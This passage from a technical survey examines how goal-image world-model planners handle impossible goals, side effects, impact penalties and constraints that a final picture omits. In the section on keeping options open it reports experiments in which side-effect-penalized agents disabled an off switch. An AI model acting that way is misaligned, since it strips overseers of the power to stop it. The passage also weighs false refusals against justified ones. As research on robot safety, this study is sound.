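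*Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this. A video generator produces a video of the task, which may show impossible movements. The method then searches for a sequence of embeddings that stays close to the video and is achievable according to the world model. In simulated navigation and manipulation, this worked better than inferring actions directly from the video, even when the video was blurred. But the method repairs a bad plan rather than rejecting it. Given a video of a hovering mug, it would presumably look for the nearest achievable sequence, which could again end with the mug on the toaster oven.

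### What a refusal would require

To decline a goal, a planner would need to estimate whether the goal can be reached. The learned step counts that worked well in Two-Room don't provide this estimate. Both halves of each training pair came from the same recording, so a route between them always existed, and the network was never trained on an unreachable goal.

Zhao and colleagues train an add-on network for this purpose, which they call a feasibility evaluator. Let $D(s,g)$ be the number of steps the agent takes from state $s$ until it first reaches target $g$. After each observed step from $s$ to $s'$, the evaluator updates its estimate:

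$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

$D(s',g)$ is zero if $s'$ satisfies the goal and infinite if the episode has ended in any other state. If the goal is unreachable, the zero case never occurs, so the estimate keeps rising. The evaluator outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, which a planner can use to calculate the chance of success within any time limit.

A single discounted value would be less useful. *SUN* (2026), a method for choosing which goals an agent should explore, uses

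$$V(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{D}\,\mathbf{1}\{D < \infty\}\big]$$

A goal's value is zero when no policy can reach it, and the paper proves that its method therefore never picks such a goal. In practice, the hard cases are goals with values just above zero. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in 50 steps has a value of 0.077, and so does a goal that it has a 10% chance of reaching in 5 steps. An operator would want the robot to attempt the first and ask about the second.

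The evaluator also needs examples of unreachable targets. Agents often learn from past episodes by treating the states they reached as the goals, which teaches them only about reachable targets. Zhao and colleagues therefore add targets from other episodes and targets that the agent's own generator invented. In their controlled experiments, agents with the evaluator pursued fewer impossible targets and performed better. The researchers built the game so that they could compute which targets were reachable, which nobody can do for a real environment such as a kitchen.

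Even a perfect evaluator can accept an impossible goal if the encoder omits the details that distinguish it from a possible one. Zhao and colleagues prove that a target representing a set of states is infeasible only if every state in the set is infeasible. A goal embedding represents every scene that the encoder maps to it. If the encoder doesn't capture a thin glass shelf, an image of a hovering mug has the same embedding as an image of a mug on a glass shelf, and the evaluator would accept the impossible image in any kitchen with such a shelf.

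A simpler approach is to refuse any goal whose remaining distance $r$ exceeds some threshold. If applied before the robot moves, this test would also reject distant but reachable goals, because latent distance levels off for faraway goals. To set a threshold with a known error rate, engineers would have to measure $r$ on many goals known to be reachable and many known to be impossible. None of the planners described so far uses $r$ this way.

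Most refusals can also be wrong even when the test is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 goal images are impossible, and the test catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It then refuses 18 impossible goals and 49 possible ones, so 73% of its refusals are mistakes. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests this trade-off for robots that search a building for a named object. An agent can answer NOT-FOUND, and the score reflects both justified refusals and false alarms. It also penalizes agents that give up before searching the room.

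Planners also need a stopping rule. V-JEPA 2-AC switched from one subgoal image to the next after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the gripper held anything. A better rule might stop the robot when $r$ has not fallen for several rounds of planning, though this could still stop it when the goal is reachable. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) trained a small world model on Super Mario Bros. and reached nearby goal images, but when the goal image was distant, Mario could not reliably get past the first major obstacle. Lack of progress is therefore a good reason to ask for help, but it doesn't prove that the goal is impossible.

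The timing of abstention also matters. For language-model agents, *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an episode as abstention only if the agent ends it by refusing or asking a question, without first taking a critical action. By this standard, a robot that stops after setting the mug on the hot oven has not abstained.

### Agents that learn their limits and robots that explain them

An agent can also learn from experience which goals it fails at. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) trains a language-model agent in a text game and has it predict its own chance of success on each goal. The agent learns these predictions from the outcomes of recent attempts, and mostly practises goals on which its predicted success has been changing. It therefore seldom returns to goals that it always fails. Predicted success doesn't change for mastered goals either, so the agent needs the predicted success rate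 itself to tell the two apart. The predictions carry over to similar goals that the agent has never tried, which would be valuable for goal images. But a low prediction only means that this agent currently fails at the goal, and learning to make such predictions takes failed attempts, which in a kitchen may mean broken mugs.

Robot policies can also act on impossible goals when the goals are given as written instructions. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave policies instructions that named objects in the scene but demanded impossible actions. Two versions of the GR00T policy moved anyway and completed some other task in 61 to 73% of episodes. The training data explain much of this, because they pair every instruction with a demonstration and never show a robot holding still. Jang and colleagues then trained a policy to hold still when the instruction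 was empty, vague or random letters. It no longer completed tasks on such inputs, but it still started moving when the instruction described something impossible.

In an older approach, the robot can show that a request is impossible and discuss it with the user. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) translates an instruction into logical formulas about what the robot senses and does over time. A program tries to construct a controller guaranteed to satisfy these formulas. If it fails, it can distinguish two reasons. The request may contradict itself, as when the robot must pick up a red block but never pick up anything, or it may depend on the surroundings, as when the robot needs a blue cube and nothing guarantees that one will appear.

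In the second case, the program works out how the surroundings could stop the robot from reaching its goal, then asks the user to confirm an assumption that would rule this out. If the user agrees, the program adds the assumption and tries again. If the user rejects every proposal, the robot does not start.

This works because people have defined in advance what counts as a cube, a full gripper or a successful pick-up. The guarantee covers only those symbols, so it doesn't cover a cube slipping out of the gripper. A goal image needs no such definitions, but it also gives the program no separate conditions to check. A planner that fails to reach the goal can therefore report only its distance from the goal, not which part of the image was impossible.

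## Side effects that an end-state picture does not rule out

Even when the goal is reachable, the robot may break something while moving the mug to exactly where the photograph shows it. Such damage is a side effect, a change the agent causes that the objective neither requires nor rules out.

### What the cost does not register

Let $w_H$ be the complete state of the kitchen at the end of a plan, and $\mathrm{cam}(w_H)$ the picture that the camera would take of it. With perfect forecasts, the cost of the plan is

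$$J = \lVert \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{cam}(w_H)) - z_g \rVert^2$$

Two plans that end in the same picture have the same cost, whatever else differs between them. The planner is therefore indifferent to changes of these kinds:

- Off camera: the arm's elbow knocks a vase off a table outside the picture.
- Hidden: the mug tips over a glass behind a row of jars.
- Invisible: a pan overheats, the arm makes noise at night, or the gripper wears out.
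- Undone before the last frame: the fridge door stands open for an hour and then closes.

PLDM's cost covers every step, so it would register the open door if the door is in view, but not the spoiled food.

### A vase next to the shortest route

Indifference to side effects does damage when the harmful plan is also the easier one. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an agent has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the agent will probably knock over the vase. Amodei and colleagues add that even a tiny advantage for the task can make a major disruption worthwhile.

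The same thing can happen with a goal image. Suppose the mug is 40 cm from its place on the shelf, the hand moves 5 cm per step and the planner looks 10 steps ahead. The direct route takes 8 steps but knocks over a vase. The detour is 60 cm long, so after 10 steps the mug is still 10 cm from its place. The embedding records the mug's distance from its place in centimetres. If the vase is in the picture, a second number is 0 while the vase stands and $v$ once it has broken. These are the squared distances to the goal embedding:

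| Position of the vase | Direct route, vase breaks | Detour, vase intact | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the frame | 0 | 100 | Direct route |
| Inside the frame, $v = 15$ | 225 | 100 | Detour |
| Inside the frame, $v = 6$ | 36 | 100 | Direct route |

Moving the camera to bring the vase into view saves the vase only if the encoder gives a broken vase more weight than 10 cm of mug movement. With a 12-step horizon, the detour would also reach the goal, so any $v$ above zero would favour it. If the vase were out of frame at that horizon, both routes would score zero, and forecast errors or random sampling would decide between them.

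The planner also has to predict the accident. If no vase breaks in the recordings, the predictor may forecast an intact one, and the direct route then gets no penalty for the breakage, even with the vase in full view. Once the vase has broken, it adds the same $v^2$ to every further plan, so the robot continues to the shelf.

### Putting back what people have moved

A goal image specifies more of the scene inside the frame than the operator intends. Suppose the operator took the photograph at noon, and by evening someone has moved a glass 20 cm to have it within reach. If the encoder records the glass's position in centimetres, as it does the mug's, the squared distance to the goal is still $20^2 = 400$ once the mug is in place. The planner can reduce this distance to zero by putting the glass back. If the person moves the glass within reach again, the next camera image shows the same difference,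 and the robot may put it back again.

For an embedding with a separate coordinate for each object, the cost splits into two parts:

$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 = (m - m_g)^2 + \sum_i v_i^2\,\big(x_i - x_i^{\text{photo}}\big)^2$$

Here $m$ is the mug's position and $m_g$ its position in the photograph, while $x_i$ is the position of another object and $v_i$ its weight. The sum penalizes any change in the other objects' positions since the operator took the picture. Amodei and colleagues discuss a similar penalty, the distance from some initial state, and call it "very naive". An agent with such a penalty would resist all change, including natural changes and the actions of other agents. Every goal image imposes this penalty on changes to whatever else is in view. A wider picture protects more objects from the robot, but the robot may also undo more of what people do.

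One way to avoid this is to compute the goal embedding partly from the current state. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) does this for world models that receive three-dimensional point clouds instead of images, using a small network that takes a target pose and the current embedding and outputs a goal embedding. On OGBench-Cube, where the target doesn't specify the arm's position, withholding the current embedding from this network lowered success by up to 10 percentage points. In a kitchen, such a network could in principle produce a goal that keeps the glass where it is now, although no bystander moved anything in these tests.

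### The frame problem

Amodei and colleagues relate side effects to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. Anyone who describes an action in logic has to state what it changes and also everything it leaves unchanged, and the second list has no obvious end. A reward designer has the same difficulty. It is easy to add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall.

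A goal image partly solves this, because a single picture specifies the state of hundreds of objects without anyone naming them. But which objects it covers depends on where the camera is, and they include things that people want to be free to move. Amodei and colleagues say the designer should have asked for the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but a photograph of the finished task does not specify those constraints.

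### A measurement from driving

The clearest measurement of such side effects comes from *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which tested a JEPA on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built from recordings. The planner receives front-camera images and, as its goal, the real image from four seconds later. It forecasts the outcome of each trajectory in a fixed set and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is nearest to the goal embedding. The objective has no term for kerbs, other cars or traffic rules.

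NAVSIM scores each scene from 0 to 100 by multiplying four safety terms with a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The four multipliers cover at-fault collisions (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). The average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC). Zhu and colleagues report the full score and the average alone, over 12,146 scenes:

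| Measure | 256 candidate trajectories | 8,192 candidate trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the multipliers | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| Full score | 67.3 | 72.9 |
| No at-fault collision | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Drivable area | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Driving direction | 94.4 | 96.7 |
| Traffic lights | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Mean distance from the goal position | 4.0 m | 2.8 m |

The multipliers lower the score by 16.8 points with the smaller set and 13.6 with the larger one. Most of that loss comes from cars leaving the drivable area rather than from collisions. The full score drops sharply because a single safety violation can reduce a scene's score to zero (*WA-JEPA*, 2026). The average without the multipliers also partly measures safety, since it includes time to collision and lane keeping.

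The benchmark is lenient in other ways. It counts only collisions that the car causes. According to *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), the scoring does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed, and the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Since other vehicles can't brake or swerve to avoid the car, the score can't reflect a pile-up that the car sets off behind it.

Some of the lost points are ordinary planning errors, since a car that ends up 4 metres from its target may be on the pavement simply because it missed. But getting closer to the goal did not always improve the drivable-area score. When Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on longer forecasts, its mean distance from the goal position fell from 6.2 to 4.0 metres, but its drivable-area score fell from 82.8 to 82.0. In a version trained on less data, the same change reduced the distance from 6.3 to 4.5 metres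 and lowered the score from 82.4 to 80.9. A larger set of candidates improved both measures. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a latent-distance objective fits the measures of position more directly than the driving score.

They also used part of the trained network in a policy that imitates human drivers. That policy was not given the future image, yet it scored 93.7 on the drivable area, compared with 86.0 for the best goal-image planner. Human drivers stay on the road, so imitating them adds a constraint that the goal image lacks.

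Goal-image planners are very rarely tested for side effects. The Traj-LeWM trials with a real arm counted collisions, but the usual benchmarks, such as Push-T and OGBench-Cube, check only whether the block, cube or arm ended up in the right place. No published test appears to place a breakable object near the route, once in view and once out of view, and count how often it breaks.

### Penalties for impact

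Research on side effects has mostly used reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a reward. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from it:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A goal-image planner could add $\beta d$ to its latent distance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid worlds. Each has a weakness:

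| Baseline | What the agent's state is compared with | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference: the agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent rescues a vase from the belt for a reward, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | It can miss harm that appears later |

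Offsetting happens because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from that world. The agent can end the penalty by letting the vase break. A goal image taken before the robot starts resembles the starting-state baseline, and taking the sushi off the belt is the same kind of mistake as putting back the glass.

For the deviation, they proposed relative reachability. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it can't (a discounted version also counts the steps). With $n$ possible states, the penalty for being in state $s$ instead of the baseline state $s'$ is the average loss of reachable states:

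$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\big\{0,\; R(s';y) - R(s;y)\big\}$$

Suppose a kitchen has a mug that can be in two places and two vases that can each be whole or broken, which makes eight states. Moving the mug carries no penalty because the robot can move it back. Breaking one vase puts four of the eight states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both gives 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the baseline state is still reachable, gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether one vase is broken or both, so it would not discourage the robot from breaking the second vase after the first.

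The simpler measure failed for this reason in a test where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Every push was irreversible, but one left the box permanently stuck in a corner. Relative reachability avoided the corner with all three baselines. With the stepwise baseline, it performed close to optimally on all the side-effect tests.

### Keeping later tasks possible

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar method from a simple idea: side effects matter because people may want something else from the same environment afterwards. The agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to reach other goals. If $F(i)$ is the probability that goal $i$ comes next and $N_i(s)$ the number of steps to reach it from state $s$, this reward is proportional to

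$$\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Breaking a vase makes every later task with that vase impossible, which lowers the sum. But later tasks with the sushi also become impossible if the diner eats it, so the agent takes the food away. Replacing $N_i(s)$ with $\max(N_i(s), N_i(s'))$, where $s'$ is the state that doing nothing would have produced, prevents this. The agent then gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In deterministic environments, the modified objective creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

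The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode. In the last test, the agent collects two coins and can get two boxes stuck on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
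| The same, with a learned approximation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. The learned approximation still ran, but it left an average of 1.04 side effects.

The 2020 paper also argues against the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to close the door. Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted does give it a reason, but that baseline can bring back offsetting. The choice of baseline remains open, and inaction can be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

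### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue other objectives. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\cdot\operatorname{mean}_i\,\big|Q_i(s,\text{wait}) - Q_i(s,a)\big|$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The mean runs over a set of auxiliary rewards. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best total the agent could earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and "wait" means doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards need not have anything to do with what people want. Turner and colleagues used just one, the output of an encoder that compresses the agent's view to a single number.

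AUP was tested in SafeLife, a game with moving patterns of cells and billions of possible states. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells, which its task reward ignores. Across four tasks, the AUP agent's score was between 28% and about 75% of an ordinary agent's. On the hardest task, where new cells appear at random, its score was 39% of the ordinary agent's, and it earned 11% more reward.

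With a naive penalty on all changes from the initial state, the agent protected the cells well in the static tasks but usually earned no reward in the task with random cells. A goal image may cause the same problem in a busy kitchen, where the planner would keep trying to return things to their old places.

These penalties have a common justification in Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their model, the agent doesn't know the true objective $R$, but at each step a person reveals it with probability $p$. Until then, the best policy maximizes

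$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

with somewhat heavier discounting of the future. The first term is the reward expected now, and the second is the agent's average ability to pursue whichever objective turns out to be the right one.

Keeping options open can also conflict with human control, because an agent has more options if nobody can stop it. In the 2018 experiments, agents with an inaction baseline disabled an off switch when the penalty counted only lost options. They left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options, but such a penalty discourages useful changes too.

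### Preferences in the state of a room

A different approach is to work out what people want from how they have left the room. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that a vase in a busy room would have broken long ago if nobody had taken care. For possible preferences $\theta$, the agent adds up the probability of every past sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that could have led to the present state $s_0$, and picks the preferences that explain this state best:

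$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ln \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Suppose a careless resident would break the vase on 10% of trips across the room and a careful one on 0.1%. After 20 trips, the vase is intact with probability 0.12 if the resident is careless and 0.98 if the resident is careful. If both types were equally likely beforehand, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that the resident is careful from 50% to 89%. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would be intact either way, so the probability stays at 50%.

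In grid-world tests, Shah and colleagues' agent avoided a vase next to the resident's usual route. It also learned to put a battery in a toy train, a side effect that the resident wanted but the impact penalties discouraged. However, it broke a vase far from the resident's route unless it was uncertain where the resident had started. In another test, an agent penalized for any deviation from the initial state immediately broke a moving train, because a broken train stays where it is. Shah and colleagues' agent gave no weight to the train's position and left it alone.

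In the kitchen, this method could treat the glass's new position as evidence of what people want, but the goal photograph would still specify the old position. Shah and colleagues add the inferred preferences to the stated objective with a weight that someone has to choose, so the two still conflict. They suggest that the robot might instead tell the person about the conflict and ask what to do.

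### What these methods would need in order to use embeddings

The grid-world methods rely on a complete list of states or on hand-written features. A goal-image planner has only embeddings and a predictor, but the predictor can supply a baseline. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC can forecast what happens if the robot stays still when it is given an action of all zeros. The forecast may be poor if the training recordings rarely show a motionless robot while other things move.

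Relative reachability would need a network that estimates whether one embedding can be reached from another. The step-count networks from Two-Room are unsuitable because they could output an ordinary number of steps for restoring a broken vase, even though it can't be restored. A feasibility evaluator like Zhao and colleagues' would fit better. The future-task penalty suits goal images in one respect, since any recorded frame can serve as a possible later goal.

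AUP already uses an encoder's output, but it needs a second network to learn the $Q$ values. Turner and colleagues found that side effects tended to increase when the encoder had more output dimensions, apparently because the auxiliary rewards became harder to learn. They tested at most 64 dimensions, while LeWorldModel uses 192.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method of inferring preferences from a state to learned features. Its algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state to find out what someone must have done to produce it. It could recover the skill of balancing on one leg from a single state of a simulated animal doing so. But the algorithm needs a simulator and a full view of the environment, and the state included joint speeds, which a photograph doesn't show.

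None of these methods can recover information that the embedding lacks. If the encoder gives a sound mug and a cracked one the same embedding, a penalty computed from embeddings can't tell them apart. The methods also can't protect a vase outside the picture. In SafeLife, the agent is always at the centre of its view and sees the cells next to it, whereas a fixed kitchen camera may not show the area around the robot's elbow. The methods could therefore help most inside the frame, where a suitable baseline would stop the robot from putting the glass back. Their effect also depends on the weights and on the choice of representation, which Amodei and colleagues note can determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing.

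*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested such a blind spot on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, trained on labelled examples of overheating, was supposed to lift the pan before the wax became too hot. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials when its world model was trained on ordinary colour images, but succeeded in every trial when an infrared camera was added.

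In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The colour-only model recognized spills once they had happened, but it had estimated the risk at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received touch readings made this mistake only once in 50 trials. The filters had access to labelled examples of the exact harm to avoid, which an impact penalty would not have. Kim and colleagues found that using the extra sensor only during training can also make the robot safer, though it then behaves more cautiously.

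## Means, order and prohibitions

An operator often cares how a robot does a job as well as how the kitchen looks afterwards. Someone who supplies a photograph of a mug on the shelf as the goal might also want the robot to move the mug gently, wash it before drying it, keep the kitchen door shut throughout, and never touch the stove. The operator has thought of all four wishes in advance but cannot express them in one picture of the finished job.

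### Achieving and maintaining

Let $s_0, \ldots, s_H$ be the states that a plan passes through. A goal of achieving concerns the last of these states, and a goal of maintaining concerns all of them:

$$\text{achieve: } s_H \in G \qquad\qquad \text{maintain: } s_t \in M \text{ for every } t$$

"Keep the door shut" and "never touch the stove" are maintenance goals. For the first, $M$ is the set of states with the door shut. "Wash before drying" concerns the order of two events, and "gently" concerns forces and speeds, which are barely visible in a single frame.

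Suppose a state consists of the mug's place and the position of the door. One plan carries the mug to the table, changes the grip and carries the mug on to the shelf. Another opens the door to make room for the elbow, moves the mug and shuts the door again:

| Step | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | counter, shut | counter, shut |
| 1 | table, shut | counter, open |
| 2 | table, shut | shelf, open |
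| 3 | shelf, shut | shelf, shut |

If a cat is waiting outside, only plan A is acceptable. But both plans end in the same frame, so an objective computed from that frame can't distinguish them.

The last frame sometimes contains evidence of earlier steps. If the robot dries a mug before washing it, the mug ends up wet and matches a goal photograph of a dry mug less well, if the encoder registers wetness. But if the robot wipes the dirty mug, washes it and wipes it again with the same towel, the result would still match the photograph.

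### Three ways to score a plan

A planner can also compare the goal embedding with the intermediate forecasts. With $d_h = \lVert \hat z_h - z_g \rVert$ for the latent distance after step $h$, three scoring rules are in use:

$$J_{\text{terminal}} = d_H, \qquad J_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} d_h, \qquad J_{\text{closest}} = \min_{1 \le h \le H} d_h$$

Suppose the mug starts 40 cm from its place on the shelf, the planner looks four steps ahead, and latent distance equals the mug's remaining distance in centimetres. The planner compares three routes:

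| Route | Distance after each step | Terminal | Sum | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the stove | 45, 40, 20, 1 | **1** | 106 | 1 |
| Across the hot stove, stopping just short | 25, 10, 3, 3 | 3 | **41** | 3 |
| Past the shelf without stopping | 30, 15, 0, 15 | 15 | 60 | **0** |

Given the same photograph, each rule selects a different route. The terminal-distance rule selects a route that avoids the stove only because that route ends 2 cm closer to the target. If the route across the stove had ended half a centimetre from the target, the planner would have taken it.

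The summed distance favours routes that approach the goal early. Terver and colleagues write that it "encourages efficient paths" and makes planning less sensitive to accumulating forecast errors. In their JEPA library, summing raised the success rate from 89% to 97% on the version of Two-Room with randomly placed walls, even though the best route there first leads away from the goal. Lanji and colleagues also sum the squared distance.

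This rule penalizes gentle movement. A robot that covers the 40 cm at 10 cm per step accumulates a cost of $30 + 20 + 10 + 0 = 60$. At 5 cm per step, the cost is 140, although the mug follows the same line to the same place.

Closest approach suits targets that the robot should pass on its way somewhere else. Sakib and colleagues use it for Graph Anchors because terminal distance favours plans that stop at each intermediate target. When they applied it to the final goal, LeWorldModel's success rose from 31% to 62% on Two-Room and from 60% to 77% on Reacher, but did not improve on a medium-sized maze. In the navigation tests, the closest-approach planner also planned twice as far ahead, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gain. For a final goal, the robot also needs to stop at the right moment, or it may carry the mug to the shelf and away again. In contact tasks, Sakib and colleagues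 execute the plan only up to its closest point.

Some planners fall between these rules. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) describes an implementation of LeWorldModel that sums the distance over the last $n$ predicted steps, so $n = 1$ gives terminal distance and $n = H$ gives the full sum. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) lists the settings for three world models from the AdaJEPA project. The planner scores every frame in two mazes, but in a pushing task it scores only the last frame for the first five rounds of replanning and every frame after that.

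Engineers have good reason to adjust which forecast steps the cost scores, because the choice strongly affects success. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that a planner often forecasts $H$ steps but executes only the first few before replanning, so terminal distance scores a moment the robot may never reach. Scoring the end of the executed part instead fixed this on Push-T and Two-Room, and summing costs fixed much of it across a broader set of tasks. On a harder Two-Room variant with a distant door, the best latent cost still reached only 26.5% success, while planners with waypoints reached between 78.8% and 92.7%. In all these cases, engineers choose the rule by its success rate, and an operator who supplies a photograph has no say in which kind of route the rule favours.

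*Traj-LeWM* scores plans by terminal distance plus a learned cost for the whole path. The learned cost comes from a small network trained to give recorded expert paths a lower cost than three alternatives: the same path with the wrong goal, the same path with noise added in the middle, and the planner's own failed attempts. Success rose from 74% to 88% on OGBench-Cube and by 3 to 7 percentage points on three other tasks. When a successful and a failed attempt had nearly the same terminal distance, the learned cost was lower for the successful one in 83 to 94% of pairs.

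An attempt is "successful" here if it reached the goal, so the network learns which paths tend to get there. If the experts in the recordings usually opened the door, the network could learn to favour doing the same.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, have a related limit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

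Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The agent can choose any of the four directions, as long as it never changes direction. In the kitchen, the robot might be allowed to turn either left or right at two junctions, as long as it turns the same way at both.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition that explains why this fails. A Markov reward can make all the policies in a set optimal, and no others, only if the set can be defined by listing the permitted actions separately for each state. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, the list has to permit both turns at both junctions, so left-right is also optimal, even though the task forbids it.

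The difficulty depends on what the state includes. If the state also records the first turn, a reward can penalize a second turn that differs from it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a simple construction like this that resolves one of the counterexamples.

An end-state goal is a special case of a Markov reward that gives 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. It can't express most of the operator's four wishes, but other Markov rewards can. A reward can subtract points whenever the door is open, the robot touches the stove or a movement is too forceful. It can also penalize drying a dirty mug, if the state records whether the mug is clean. A goal image therefore leaves these wishes out because it specifies only the goal state, not because of the limits on Markov rewards in Abel and colleagues' theorem.

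Summed distance is also a Markov reward, with $-d_h$ as the reward at each step. Closest approach is not, as these three-step plans show:

| Distances | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| 0, 5, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 5 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

The last step makes no difference in the first two plans, because the agent has already reached the goal, but the same choice of last step decides which of the other two plans is better. A Markov reward cannot depend on whether the agent was at the goal earlier, so it must give that step the same value in both cases. It could capture the difference only if the state included the smallest distance so far.

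Abel and colleagues also point out that a goal doesn't rank failures. In a grid with a fire, an agent that walks into the flames and an agent that stays at the start both miss the goal, but the first outcome is clearly worse. Latent distance ranks failures by how closely they resemble the goal photograph, not by how much harm they do. A ranking of trajectories could capture the difference in harm. It could also put reaching the goal safely within 30 steps first, with reaching a subgoal within 20 steps as an acceptable alternative.

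Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward, or establish that none exists, when the environment is finite and the designer knows it completely. The designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in, because the same task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A kitchen that a robot knows only through images doesn't meet these conditions.

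### A picture of what to avoid

A system can accept a prohibition as an image if it has a separate input for it. The image itself has no way to mark its contents as forbidden. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, built such a system as a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. With $z_c$ for the embedding of the forbidden image, a path is acceptable if

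$$\max_h\, \mathrm{sim}(\hat z_h, z_c) < \kappa$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a learned measure of similarity and $\kappa$ is a threshold. The maximum makes this a goal of maintaining, since one bad moment is enough to violate it. The filter lets an action through only if it estimates that the robot could still avoid the forbidden state afterwards.

In tests with a real Franka arm, a person steered a brush to sweep small objects across a table. The forbidden image showed the objects in a region they should not enter. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 of these sweeps with the filter on. Less than 2% of the time, the objects came closer to the forbidden arrangement than the threshold allowed.

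The system needed more than the image because similarity between raw embeddings was unreliable. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a further network on 300 recordings with labelled object positions, and used labelled pairs of images to set the threshold. In a simulated driving task, the filter kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states with this network and 83.6% without it.

These labels determine what the image prohibits. In the sweeping task, they covered only object positions, so the image prohibited an arrangement of objects but not, for example, the arm pose it also showed. To prohibit touching the stove, someone would have to label contact, and an image of the gripper on the front burner might not cover an elbow on the back one. The method also assumes that the prohibited image resembles those in the world model's training data.

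### Several pictures in a row

Subgoal images let the operator specify an order. For "wash before drying", the operator could supply pictures of the mug under the tap, in the towel and on the shelf, in that order. The operator chooses these intermediate states, as the experimenters did with V-JEPA 2-AC's three-image schedule. The planner is still free to choose how it gets from one image to the next, so it can open the door after the first and close it before the second.

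A goal video narrows this freedom, because it gives a target for every frame:

$$J_{\text{video}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert \hat z_h - z_h^{\text{video}} \rVert^2$$

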